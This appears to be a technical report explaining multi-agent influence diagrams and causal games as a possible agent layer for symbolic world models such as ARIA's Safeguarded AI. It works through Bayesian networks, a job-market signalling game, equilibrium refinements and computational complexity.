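# Multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games as a language for agents in world models

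## What must a world model be able to say about agents?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that shows what several agents decide, what each of them knows when deciding, and what each wants. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows represent causal relationships, so it can also be used to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the situation. AI safety researchers use both to study when an AI system would have reason to manipulate or control people.

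The two formalisms might also serve as one component of a world model. A world model is a representation of how some part of the world works that can be used to compute predictions and the effects of actions. Examples include a weather simulation and a spreadsheet of a firm's cash flow. The agent layer is the part that represents decision-makers (people, companies or AI systems) and their options, knowledge and aims.

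### The case for symbolic world models

A neural network stores what it has learned about the world in millions or billions of numerical weights, where people can't simply look it up. A symbolic world model consists of named variables, rules, equations or program code. People can read and correct it, and a proof checker can establish what follows from it, even for situations nobody has tried.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that relies on the last of those properties. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out the underlying scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.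 Because the proof depends on the world model, a proof about a power-grid controller gives little assurance if the model of the grid leaves out what the operators do when an alarm goes off.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's first call for theory proposals, listed many kinds of model that the modelling language should ideally cover. They included Bayesian networks and structural causal models (both explained below) and several kinds of model with decision-makers, from Markov decision processes, which have one, to games with any number of players and games with very large populations of players. Influence diagrams were not on the list, though ARIA discouraged proposals that fit poorly with a probabilistic or a causal approach.

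The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then its director, explained that general-purpose AI was improving too fast for specialised machine-learning work to be worth funding, and that the modelling toolkit should grow to cover, among other things, "auditable multi-agent systems". In the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann asks for a common base in which experts can express and combine their own modelling languages. It must handle continuous and discrete quantities, ordinary probability and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, and counterfactual specifications, such as a limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

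Ammann's account of the language includes nothing specifically for decision-makers. Yet the applications listed in the thesis include hospital triage, transport routing and macroeconomic modelling, which all involve many people who respond to the rules. The theory projects show a similar gap. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 of them in August 2026, 15 still active, and no title mentions games or influence diagrams. One active project, at Oxford, concerns the formal certification of AI agents. Titles are weak evidence, since a general theory of how systems fit together could include games. However, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog, reported that ARIA had removed all but a few theory teams from the main project, leaving a software core, a theory of building systems out of smaller ones, and example applications.

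The 2025 post *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes building a powerful world model with no agent attached, from which people could read off the knowledge they need. The motive is very different here, because the post's author doubts that anyone will solve the full problem of aligning superhuman AI in time. Reading the model should be hard in a familiar way, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once.

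The argument that such a model could exist starts from the observation that people understand complicated things by splitting them into parts. This suggests that the world itself has a layered structure, with each layer simple given the ones before. The shortest complete description of the world would use those layers to store shared information only once. A strong enough compression process should therefore produce a readable model, if length is measured in a language people can read, such as Python. The process need not itself manipulate symbols, which is the author's answer to the poor record of symbolic learning.

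The premise is weaker than it looks. Native speakers follow grammar rules they cannot state, and a good scientist's sense of which problems are promising is hardly a set of readable rules. Short programs can also be very hard to understand. The author thinks only one of the agenda's three subproblems, learning abstractions from data, has a well-developed theory, and calls another "basically greenfield". It is also doubtful that such a model can leave out agents. The author lists simulated superintelligences among the dangers to avoid, but also wants the model to trace a geopolitical event down to its effect on an acquaintance in a particular job at a particular company, and that effect depends on many decisions along the way.

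Readable models learned from experience already exist on a small scale. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI system explore the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games come without stated rules or goals. The system wrote its guesses as small Python programs. After each batch of actions, it retested every guess against everything it had seen, and it could not continue exploring until it had revised or dropped the ones that failed. It then condensed the remaining guesses into a median of six object types and ten rules per game, and restated them in the proof language Lean. The resulting models reproduced a winning run for all 183 levels.

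In all six attempts on two altered levels, the system also proved that the level could not be won within its action budget. But only four of the six proofs gave the true minimum number of actions needed to win. The other two were valid proofs about slightly wrong models, and the system corrected them after learning that the level could be won in fewer actions.

Those games are deterministic and have a single player. For games with opponents, the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes work in which a language model turns written rules into a program that lists legal moves and computes their results. A search algorithm then looks for good moves. Such a program specifies which moves a player may make, but not which one the player will choose.

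### Why an agent is not a thermostat

ARIA is now investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, a formalism in which tokens carrying data move through a network at partly random times. In *SDCPNs*, a notebook post from September 2026, ARIA uses them to model a supplier that delivers liquid nitrogen by road. In one version, a sensor orders a refill when a customer's tank falls to 16 units. The customer uses 0.80 units an hour, another 0.16 boil off, and the tanker takes six hours on average to arrive. Sixteen units last about 17 hours, so the tanker normally arrives well before the tank is empty.

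Suppose the supplier quietly lowers the threshold to 5 units. Five units last a little over five hours, so the average tanker arrives too late. In the model, the sensor applies whatever threshold it has, and the customer goes on drawing 0.80 units an hour. A real plant manager who heard about the new threshold would slow the line, rent a second tank or look for another supplier, while one who had not heard would run out of gas. The outcome depends on who knew about the change, even though the change to the equipment is the same in both cases.

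An extra rule that customers draw less below some threshold would cover only that one change. Every other change would need its own rule, and nobody has data on reactions to changes that have not happened yet. The learned game models show this limit of fixed rules. When Pan and colleagues altered how clicks worked in one game, the old model rejected all 4,031 test transitions. It could detect the new behaviour but not predict it. With people there is at least a basis for prediction, since the manager's aims stay much the same while the behaviour shifts.

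Hammond, Everitt and colleagues make the same point in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, using the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. If someone interferes with the grass, Jones can change how he uses the sprinkler only if he learns of the interference before he decides. A model that includes agents therefore has to distinguish changes the agents can adapt to from changes they don't learn of in time.

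### Background from probability and game theory

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable with a probability table. Arrows run into a node from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. The arrows never form a loop. Each table gives the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values.

Take Jones's garden, with invented numbers. It rains on 30% of days. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry days and 10% of rainy ones. The grass is wet if it has rained or the sprinkler has run, and wet grass tends to make the garden path slippery. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of the garden (the bar means "given"):

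P(rain, sprinkler, grass, path) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(grass | rain, sprinkler) × P(path | grass)

Four yes-or-no variables have 16 joint outcomes, so listing their probabilities takes 15 separate numbers. The tables take nine, and the difference grows quickly in larger networks.

The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. No arrow runs from the rain to the path because rain affects the path only through the grass, so someone who already knows the grass is wet learns nothing more about the path from hearing that it rained. In technical terms, the grass *d-separates* the rain from the path. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, until someone observes the variable in the middle.

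By contrast, observing a common effect, or something further downstream, opens a route that was closed. If Jones tossed a coin to decide whether to run the sprinkler, the sprinkler and the rain would be independent. But anyone who then found the grass wet and the sprinkler off could conclude that it had rained. Two variables are d-separated when every route between them is closed, and they are then independent whatever the probabilities in the tables.

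The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question we can ask a model: seeing, intervening, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the garden example, we can ask a question at each level about wet grass and a sprinkler that is off, and the three answers differ.

- Seeing. A neighbour looks over the fence and notices that the sprinkler is off. Jones seldom waters in the rain, so this makes rain more likely, and the chance of wet grass is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%.
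- Intervening. The neighbour cuts off the sprinkler's water before dawn, whatever the weather. To compute the effect, one replaces the sprinkler's table with "always off" and leaves the rest alone. The sprinkler's silence is no longer a clue about the weather, and the chance of wet grass is 30%.
- Imagining otherwise. Today the sprinkler ran and the grass is wet. Would it have been wet if the sprinkler had stayed off? The sprinkler's having run suggests a dry day, with only a 5% chance of rain, so the answer is 5%.

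The third calculation involves updating the probabilities of background facts given what actually happened, making the imagined change, and computing the result. It requires a *structural causal model*, which is richer than a graph with probability tables. This model puts all chance into separate background variables, and every other variable is fully determined by its parents. Hammond and colleagues concede that such deterministic relationships are often hard to establish in practice.

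So far the sprinkler's table has only described a habit. To treat Jones as an agent, we give each outcome a utility, a number for how much he wants it, and assume that he picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose wet grass is worth 10 to him and running the sprinkler costs 4. If he can see the weather, he waters only on dry days and expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. If he can't see it, his best option is to water every day, which gives him 6, so seeing the weather is worth 1.2 to him. If the cost rises to 12 and he knows it, he stops watering altogether. The model now computes the sprinkler's table from Jones's aims and information.

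With several agents, the best choice for one depends on what the others do. Game theorists traditionally draw these situations as a *game tree*. For example, a job applicant is either diligent or lazy and can take a degree before applying to a firm. The firm sees the degree but not the temperament. The tree starts with a chance move that sets the applicant's temperament, then branches for the applicant's choice and again for the firm's. It ends in eight leaves, each with a payoff for the applicant and one for the firm.

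The firm moves at four points in this tree but cannot tell all of them apart. An *information set* groups the points that look alike to the player about to move. The firm has two such sets, "degree" and "no degree", and must apply the same rule at every point in a set.

A game tree shows the order of play well, but it is worse at showing how variables depend on each other. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, birds want the seeds that Jones sometimes sows, and they can see only whether the sprinkler is on. The watering affects how well they eat only by giving them a clue for deciding whether to come. The graph shows this directly, because the only directed path from sprinkler to food runs through the birds' decision. In a tree, one would have to work it out from the payoffs. Since every causal game can be converted into a game tree, the reasons to use the graph are that it makes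 such dependencies visible and that it has a causal interpretation.

### Seven requirements for an agent layer

The following list of requirements is original to this report. Six of them have some basis in what a research programme or group has asked for or built, but the fifth does not. The tests mostly use the example of the applicant and the firm.

1. Predict behaviour. Test: given each agent's options, knowledge and aims, the model yields probabilities for what each will do. ARIA implied as much when it put multi-player games on its wish list.

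2. Predict responses to interventions. Test: if the state makes degrees free, the model gives one forecast for the case where applicants and firms hear of it before choosing and another for the case where they do not. The source is the distinction that Hammond and colleagues draw for Mr Jones.

3. Answer counterfactuals. Test: given that the firm turned down an applicant without a degree, the model yields the probability that it would have hired the same person with one. Ammann needs this level for any specification that compares harm with a do-nothing alternative.

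4. Expose incentives. Test: a user can find out which variables an agent would gain by influencing, without running every scenario. Hammond and colleagues want causal models partly for this purpose, and argue that nobody can make sense of manipulation or intent without one.

5. Represent beliefs about beliefs. Test: the model can describe an applicant who is wrong about what the firm thinks a degree proves, and predict what the applicant then does. Neither version of ARIA's plans asks for it. Ammann does ask for two kinds of uncertainty, but these belong to the person building the model, not to one agent wondering about another's mind. The need arises from game theory, where the standard game tree assumes that all players know the whole tree and know that the others know it. Real applicants and firms have no such luck, and deception depends on the difference.

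6. Join with other models and run over time. Test: the agents' decisions can feed a physical model such as the nitrogen tank, take its readings back, and repeat for a year of hourly steps without anyone redrawing the diagram. ARIA asked for three ways of combining models: switching between regimes, running side by side with agreement at the boundary, and feeding one model's output into another. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, supply a general mathematics for such joins. They work it out in detail for Petri nets and for a simple kind of deterministic machine, neither of which has aims.

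7. Be obtainable from evidence and readable by people. Test: an outsider can trace each arrow and number to data or to a stated assumption, and an expert in the subject can spot a deliberately planted mistake. The *Research Agenda* makes readability a defining property of the model it wants. Ammann gives a practical reason: as machines take over the proving, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then be able to audit. Pan and colleagues met both halves of the requirement for puzzle games, where the system could try an action and see the result thousands of times over. An applicant's aims never show up on the screen in that way, and a modeller has to infer them from what the applicant does.

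## How does a multi-agent influence diagram describe and solve a game?

### From one decision-maker to several

Decision analysts devised the influence diagram in the mid-1970s as an alternative to the decision tree, whose branches multiply with every new variable. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node. A decision node has a list of options instead of a probability table, and a utility node holds a number the decision-maker wants to maximize.

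In Mr Jones's garden, rain and grass are chance nodes, the sprinkler is a decision node, and arrows run from the grass and the sprinkler to Jones's utility. The arrow from the rain to the sprinkler is now an information link, meaning Jones sees the weather before he chooses.

The original influence diagrams had one decision-maker. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended them to several by assigning each decision and each utility to an agent. A longer journal version, Koller and Milch (2003), has the same title. Their motive was mostly computational. They thought that the difficulty of computing equilibria in large games had held back the practical use of game theory, and that the traditional ways of writing games down hide structure that could make the computation easier.

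In one example, a road is being built past pairs of landowners. When the road reaches a pair, each landowner in the pair puts up one of three kinds of building. According to Nowicki's lecture slides, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, the MAID for n pairs has about 6n variables, while the game tree has about 3²ⁿ leaves. For ten pairs, that is about 60 variables and nearly 3.5 billion leaves.

### Tables, decision rules and equilibrium

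*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a MAID as a directed acyclic graph plus a set of probability tables. The graph's nodes are chance, decision and utility variables, and each decision and utility belongs to one agent. Each chance and utility variable has a table that gives its probabilities conditional on its parents. The parents' values fully determine a utility's value. Decisions have no tables, because the agents will supply them.

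At each decision D, an agent follows a decision rule π_D(d | pa_D), which gives the probability of choosing option d when D's parents, the things the agent observes, have the values pa_D. A pure rule assigns probability 1 to one option for each observation. An agent's policy consists of the rules for all its decisions, and a policy profile π contains the policies of all the agents.

Once there is a rule for every decision, no node lacks a table and the MAID has become an ordinary Bayesian network. The probability of any complete outcome is

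P^π(outcome) = ∏ P(v | pa_V) × ∏ π_D(d | pa_D)

where the first product runs over the chance and utility variables and the second over the decisions. Agent i's expected utility, EU^i(π), is the sum of the average values of its utility variables under this distribution.

A policy profile π is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy. In symbols, EU^i(π) ≥ EU^i(σ^i, π^−i) for every agent i and every alternative policy σ^i, where π^−i denotes the other agents' policies. The definition does not specify how the agents would come to play such a profile.

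### The hiring game

We can now add numbers to the previous section's example of the applicant and the firm. As Fox (2024) notes in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, the game is a variation on the economist Michael Spence's job-market signalling game. The applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2 and otherwise lazy. The applicant knows which, but the firm sees only the applicant's education.

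The worker gets 5 for being hired. Going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard worker. The table gives the worker's payoff first and the firm's second.

| Temperament | University | Job offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
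| Hard-working | no | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | no | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The MAID has five nodes (temperament, university, job offer and the two utilities) connected by seven arrows. Two arrows are information links, from temperament to university and from university to the job offer. The worker's utility depends on temperament, university and the job offer, while the firm's depends only on temperament and the job offer. No arrow runs from temperament to the job offer, because the firm cannot see temperament, and none runs from university to the firm's utility, because the firm doesn't value education for its own sake.

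We find the equilibria by starting with the firm's decision. Let p be the probability that a worker is hard-working, given the education the firm sees. Hiring gives the firm 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, and rejecting gives it −p. The firm therefore prefers to hire when p is above 1/3, prefers to reject when it is below 1/3, and is indifferent at 1/3.

Let x be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and y the probability that it hires a non-graduate. A degree raises the worker's expected payoff from employment by 5(x − y). If this gain is less than 1, nobody wants to study. If it is between 1 and 2, only hard-working people do, and if it is more than 2, everyone does.

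- Nobody studies. Half of the non-graduates are hard-working, so p = 1/2 and the firm hires them all. A degree then cannot improve anyone's chances, whatever the firm would do if it met a graduate. The worker gets 5.
- Everyone studies. Half of the graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires every graduate. Lazy people find this worth the cost of 2 as long as the firm would hire a non-graduate with probability 3/5 or less. The worker gets 4 or 3 depending on temperament, which averages 7/2.
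- All the hard-working study and none of the lazy do. The firm would then hire graduates and nobody else, the gain from a degree would be 5, and lazy people would study too. This cannot be an equilibrium.
- Some of the hard-working study and none of the lazy do. The hard-working must be indifferent, so the gain is exactly 1. Graduates are certain to be hard-working, which makes x equal to 1 and y equal to 4/5. A firm that hires only some non-graduates must be indifferent about them, so p has to be 1/3. That happens when exactly half of the hard-working study. The worker gets 4, whatever the temperament.

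The remaining possibility is that all the hard-working people and some of the lazy ones study. This is not an equilibrium, because the firm would hire every graduate and no one else, so the rest of the lazy people would study too. There are therefore three families of equilibria, with payoffs to the worker of 5, 4 and 7/2, which matches the list Hammond and colleagues give. The firm gets 1/2 in all three. Studying itself lowers the worker's payoff, and in this game degrees bring the firm no gain on average.

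The product formula gives the probability of any outcome. In the equilibrium where half of the hard-working workers go to university, the chance that a worker is hard-working, skips university and gets the job is 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 1/5.

### Who needs to know whose decision rule?

In that calculation, the firm needed to know who studies to interpret a degree, and the worker needed to know whom the firm hires to work out what a degree was worth. Koller and Milch call a decision D′ strategically relevant to another decision D if the agent choosing at D has to consider the decision rule at D′ to find its best rule at D.

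Knowing the rule an agent uses to decide is different from seeing what it decided. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of two self-driving taxis choosing between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. If both choose the same hotel, each is less likely to find a passenger there. The second taxi can see where the first has parked, so it doesn't need to know the first taxi's rule. But the first taxi needs to know the second's rule, because it has to foresee how the second will react to its choice.

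We can test whether D′ is strategically relevant to D from the graph, without any numbers. We give D′ an extra parent that stands for its decision rule, then check whether D and its parents d-separate this extra node from the utilities that D's owner can still affect. If they do, D′ is irrelevant to D. If they don't, D′ is relevant for some choice of numbers, though perhaps not for those in the game at hand.

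In the hiring game, the firm's rule is relevant to the worker because an unblocked path runs from it through the job offer to the worker's utility. The worker's rule is also relevant to the firm, because the firm uses the degree as a clue to the worker's temperament. In this case the extra node represents the worker's rule and points into university, which the firm observes. University is a common effect of the worker's rule and temperament, and observing a common effect opens the path between its causes. That path continues from temperament to the firm's utility.

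The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from D′ to D whenever D′ is relevant to D. In the taxi game, the only arrow goes from the second taxi's decision to the first's. In the hiring game, arrows go both ways, and we had to solve for both agents at once because of this loop.

### Solving a game from the back

A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve without the rest. In a game tree, it is a branch with everything that follows from it, provided that the cut does not divide an information set. In a MAID, it starts from a set of variables that meets two conditions:

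1. If the set includes a decision, it also includes every variable whose table or decision rule is relevant to that decision.
2. If it includes two variables, it also includes everything on any directed path between them.

Fixing the values of the variables outside the set then gives a smaller game. The whole game is a subgame of itself, so the interesting subgames are the proper ones, which leave out part of the game.

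The hiring game has no proper subgames because of the loop. Hammond and colleagues change only the vacancy, to one where education matters but temperament doesn't. For illustration, we can keep the firm's payoffs but replace "hard-working" with "graduate", so the firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate and −1 for rejecting a graduate.

The game tree keeps the same shape. The firm still can't see the worker's temperament, so each of its information sets includes nodes from both the hard-working and lazy halves of the tree. Any cut would split one of these sets, so the tree has no proper subgames. In the MAID, an arrow from university to the firm's utility has replaced the one from temperament. The firm knows whether the worker went to university, and this and its own choice determine its utility, so the worker's decision rule is no longer relevant to the firm's decision.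 Hammond and colleagues find three smaller diagrams inside this MAID, each with two subgames.

We can work backwards from the firm's decision. The firm hires graduates, since 3 is better than −1, and rejects non-graduates, since 0 is better than −2. If we replace its decision with a chance node that follows this rule, the worker faces an ordinary one-person problem. The worker gets 4 or 3 by going to university and 0 by not going, so every worker goes.

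The same method works on larger games. One first groups any decisions that lie on a common loop in the relevance graph. There are no loops between the groups, so one can start with a group that depends on no other, find an equilibrium for it, turn its decisions into chance nodes, and move on to the next group. A group with one decision needs only a search for the best rule, while a larger group is itself a small game and needs a general equilibrium solver.

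How much time this saves depends on the game. Hammond and colleagues tested a family of games in which everyone places a coin at the same time. The first player wins only if every coin shows heads, and the other players pair off for separate games of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The tree for such a game has no proper subgames, but in the MAID each pair's game is a proper subgame, so a solver can solve the pairs separately and then assign heads to the first player. With nine players, this was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree. Hammond and colleagues designed this family to separate neatly, and they expect no speed-up when neither representation has proper subgames, which is the case for the hiring game.

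### Empty threats and small mistakes

Subgames also help to rule out implausible equilibria. In one Nash equilibrium of the education-only variant, every worker studies. In another, the firm rejects every applicant and nobody studies. No worker gains by studying, because the firm would reject a graduate too. The firm loses nothing by this rule, because no graduate ever applies. If one did, the firm would do better to hire them, which is why game theorists call its rule a non-credible threat.

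A subgame perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that can arise under some policy profile. In the MAID, this condition excludes the equilibrium with the harsh firm, because in one subgame the worker has already studied. In the tree, it excludes no Nash equilibria, because the only subgame is the whole game. The extra subgames of a MAID can therefore narrow the set of predicted outcomes as well as reduce the computation needed to find them.

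Subgame perfection still leaves some fragile equilibria. Hammond and colleagues describe two warehouse robots. The first fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly, and it sometimes breaks things when it moves quickly. The second sees the speed and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs breakages but may get in the first robot's way. Their average payoffs, with the first robot's given first, are:

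| | Second robot patrols | Second robot doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

The second robot's best rule is to patrol only when the first moves quickly. The first robot then gets 2 either way, so both speeds are consistent with subgame perfection. Suppose the second robot occasionally does the opposite of what it intended. A slip gives the first robot 4 instead of 2 after a quick move, but 1 instead of 2 after a slow move, so moving quickly is better if there is any chance of a slip.

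Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium builds on this idea by using altered games in which every agent must choose every option with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of Nash equilibria of these altered games as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero.

A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. In a cyber-war example from Hammond and colleagues' 2021 work, two governments use algorithms to decide whether to attack each other. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, but only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect, because attacking is never worse than holding back and is better if the other side attacks by mistake.

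Neither refinement rules out any equilibrium of the hiring game. The game has no proper subgames, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't help either, because it requires only that some pattern of mistakes support the equilibrium. For example, the equilibrium where everyone studies and the firm would reject a non-graduate survives if lazy people skip university by mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones, since a non-graduate is then probably lazy. The equilibrium where nobody studies and the mixed equilibrium also survive.

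### Turning trees into diagrams and back

You can turn a MAID into a game tree by ordering its variables so that each comes after its parents, then branching on each variable in turn. Two decision points go into the same information set if they belong to the same decision and the agent has observed the same things at both. Several trees may represent one MAID, because variables that don't depend on each other can come in any order.

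Converting a game tree into a MAID requires knowledge that isn't in the tree. In the hiring tree, a modeller has to recognise that the firm's four decision points all concern the same job offer. Hammond and colleagues treat this as information that people have when they model a situation but lose when they draw the tree. Without this knowledge, the modeller can make each information set a separate variable, which produces a larger but still correct MAID.

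Hammond and colleagues prove that both conversions preserve each agent's strategic options and the resulting expected utilities. Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria therefore carry over in both directions. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the MAID. Subgame perfect equilibria carry over from the MAID to the tree, but not always from the tree to the MAID, as the harsh firm example shows.

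A MAID never takes more space than the game tree, as long as its tables can also be written in a branching form. It can be exponentially smaller when each variable has few parents, for the same reason that a Bayesian network's tables take fewer numbers than a list of all the joint outcomes. This advantage disappears if every variable depends on all the earlier ones.

Game trees are better than MAIDs for games in which some branches are much longer than others. For example, a negotiation might end if the first offer succeeds and otherwise run for ten more rounds. The MAID needs variables for all ten rounds, with dummy values when the talks end early, and the graph doesn't show that most of these variables are often unused. MAIDs are also awkward for games in which the order of moves varies, for a similar reason.

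### Agents that forget

When an agent makes more than one decision, what it remembers matters. An agent has perfect recall if each of its later decisions has information links from all its earlier decisions and from everything it observed when making them. Sufficient recall is a weaker condition, which requires only that the relevance graph, restricted to the agent's own decisions, has no loops. For example, someone who has forgotten by Thursday what they chose for lunch on Monday lacks perfect recall, but has sufficient recall if Monday's choice makes no difference to Thursday's.

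A MAID with sufficient recall has at least one Nash equilibrium and at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. Without sufficient recall, it may have neither. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice and Bob play matching pennies, but Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game. By then he has forgotten what he submitted, and he forfeits if his two moves differ.

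Bob wins 1 if his coin matches Alice's and loses 1 otherwise, including when he forfeits. He chooses heads with probability p in advance and q on the day. If Alice always played the same side, Bob would choose that side both times, and she would want to switch. So Alice must randomize in any equilibrium, and she will only do that if Bob is as likely to choose two heads as two tails. This requires pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q = 1.

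But then his moves disagree at least half the time. His wins and losses in the other cases cancel out, so he loses at least 1/2 on average. He could get at least 0 by always choosing the side Alice plays more often, so there is no equilibrium.

The problem arises because we assumed that Bob randomises separately at each decision. Policies of this kind are called behavioural, and they are the only kind considered so far. Under a mixed policy, an agent randomises once at the start and then follows a fixed plan. For example, Bob can toss one coin beforehand to choose between "heads twice" and "tails twice". This is an equilibrium if Alice plays heads half the time, and every MAID has at least one equilibrium in mixed policies. However, allowing mixed policies changes the model. The coin toss becomes a new node in the graph, with arrows into both of Bob's decisions because he knows the result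 when he makes each one.

An agent can also forget whether it has already acted, which Fox and colleagues call absent-mindedness. In their example, borrowed from earlier game theory, a driver passes two motorway exits that look alike. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. Since she can't tell which exit she has reached, she has to use the same rule at both. Always leaving gives her 0 and never leaving gives her 1. If she leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, she gets 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 on average. A mixed policy does worse here, because it picks one of the two fixed rules in advance and so gives her at most 1.

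These cases arise in ordinary settings. Fox and colleagues point out that a team whose members can't communicate is like a single forgetful agent. An agent that applies the same memoryless rule at every time step is absent-minded in the formal sense, and many artificial agents in repeated environments work that way. Games that never end may have no equilibrium when such agents play them.

### How hard is the computation?

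Fox and colleagues also work out how the difficulty grows with the size of the MAID. The simplest task is to compute an agent's expected utility when all the policies are fixed. This amounts to computing probabilities in a Bayesian network, which is hard in general but manageable when the graph has low treewidth (roughly, when it resembles a tree).

Deciding whether an agent can get more than a given payoff against fixed opponents is NP^PP-complete in general, because it involves searching through possible policies and solving a hard probability problem to check each one. With low treewidth, each policy is easy to check, but the search remains and the problem is still NP-complete. It becomes tractable only if the agent also has few decisions and observes few things at each. Verifying that a given profile is a Nash equilibrium is about as hard.

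An equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard, so no fast method is known. If agents lack sufficient recall, even deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can decide it. For forgetful players in game trees, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) also reports a lower complexity class for equilibria in mixed policies than in behavioural ones.

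These are worst cases, and some games are much easier. If the relevance graph for all the agents together has no loops, the game has an equilibrium in pure policies, and one can find it quickly when agents observe few things and each best response is easy to compute. The education-only variant is one such game.

Another way to reduce the computation is to look for a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted mediator privately recommends a policy to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. Fox and colleagues define a version for MAIDs in which the mediator reveals the recommendation for each decision only when the agent reaches that decision. If agents have sufficient recall and the treewidth is low, one can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

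Their example is a different hiring game, in which Alice sends Bob a signal that costs nothing. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium, Bob never hires her, and the payoffs are 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob. In the new version of the equilibrium, the mediator tells Alice which signal to send only if she is hard-working. A lazy Alice has to guess and is right half the time, so when Bob sees the correct signal, she is hard-working with probability 2/3. Bob then hires her, and the average payoffs rise to 3.5 and 6.5. Most real labour markets have no such mediator, so a world model that used this equilibrium would be predicting the outcome under a different institution.

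*Reasoning about Causality in Games* comes from the maintainers of PyCID, an open-source Python library for building and solving MAIDs. The code for the hiring game is about thirty lines. It lists the seven arrows, assigns the decisions and utilities to their owners, and gives a formula for each utility. PyCID finds all the pure Nash and subgame perfect equilibria by itself. To find equilibria with randomisation in two-agent games, it converts the MAID into a payoff table and passes the table to another program, Nashpy. PyCID handles observations and interventions but not counterfactuals.

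### One game, three predictions

The first requirement for an agent layer was to give probabilities for what each agent will do. For the hiring game, the MAID gives three sets of probabilities, with 0%, 25% or 100% of workers going to university, depending on the equilibrium. Nothing in the graph or the payoffs determines which equilibrium to predict.

Even a single equilibrium can leave some behaviour undetermined. When nobody studies, the firm may plan to hire a graduate with any probability from 0 to 1, because it never has to act on that plan. This will matter in the next section, where someone forces a worker to go to university.

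A modeller can still draw conclusions that hold in every equilibrium, such as that at least 85% of workers get a job and that the firm's average payoff is 1/2. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking questions in this form, or reporting the highest and lowest values across all the equilibria. They also mention putting a probability on each policy profile, which would produce a single forecast. Those probabilities would have to come from another source, such as data on how many people in a comparable labour market have degrees.

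Real agents face the same uncertainty as the modeller. Suppose the worker expects the equilibrium in which nobody studies, and so stays at home, while the firm expects the one in which everyone studies, and so rejects non-graduates. Each follows a policy from an equilibrium, but the worker ends up with 0 and the firm with −1/2 on average, an outcome that appears in none of the three predictions.

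## What changes when the arrows are read as causes?

A MAID predicts how agents will play a game as it stands. It can also predict what would happen if somebody changed the game, but only if its arrows represent causes, which they needn't in an ordinary MAID. A Bayesian network in which a slippery path points to wet grass can give exactly the same probabilities as one in which wet grass points to a slippery path. But if Mr Jones spreads grit on the path, the first network wrongly implies that this dries the grass.

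Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents use. A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that gives correct answers about interventions when we replace tables as we did for Jones's sprinkler. If an intervention gives the variables in a set Y the values y, any outcome that agrees with y has the probability

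P^π_y(outcome) = ∏ P^π(v | pa_V)

where the product runs over the variables outside Y and uses the decision rules in π for any decisions among them. Outcomes that disagree with y have probability zero. This is a hard intervention. A soft intervention gives a variable a new table, and perhaps new parents, instead of a fixed value.

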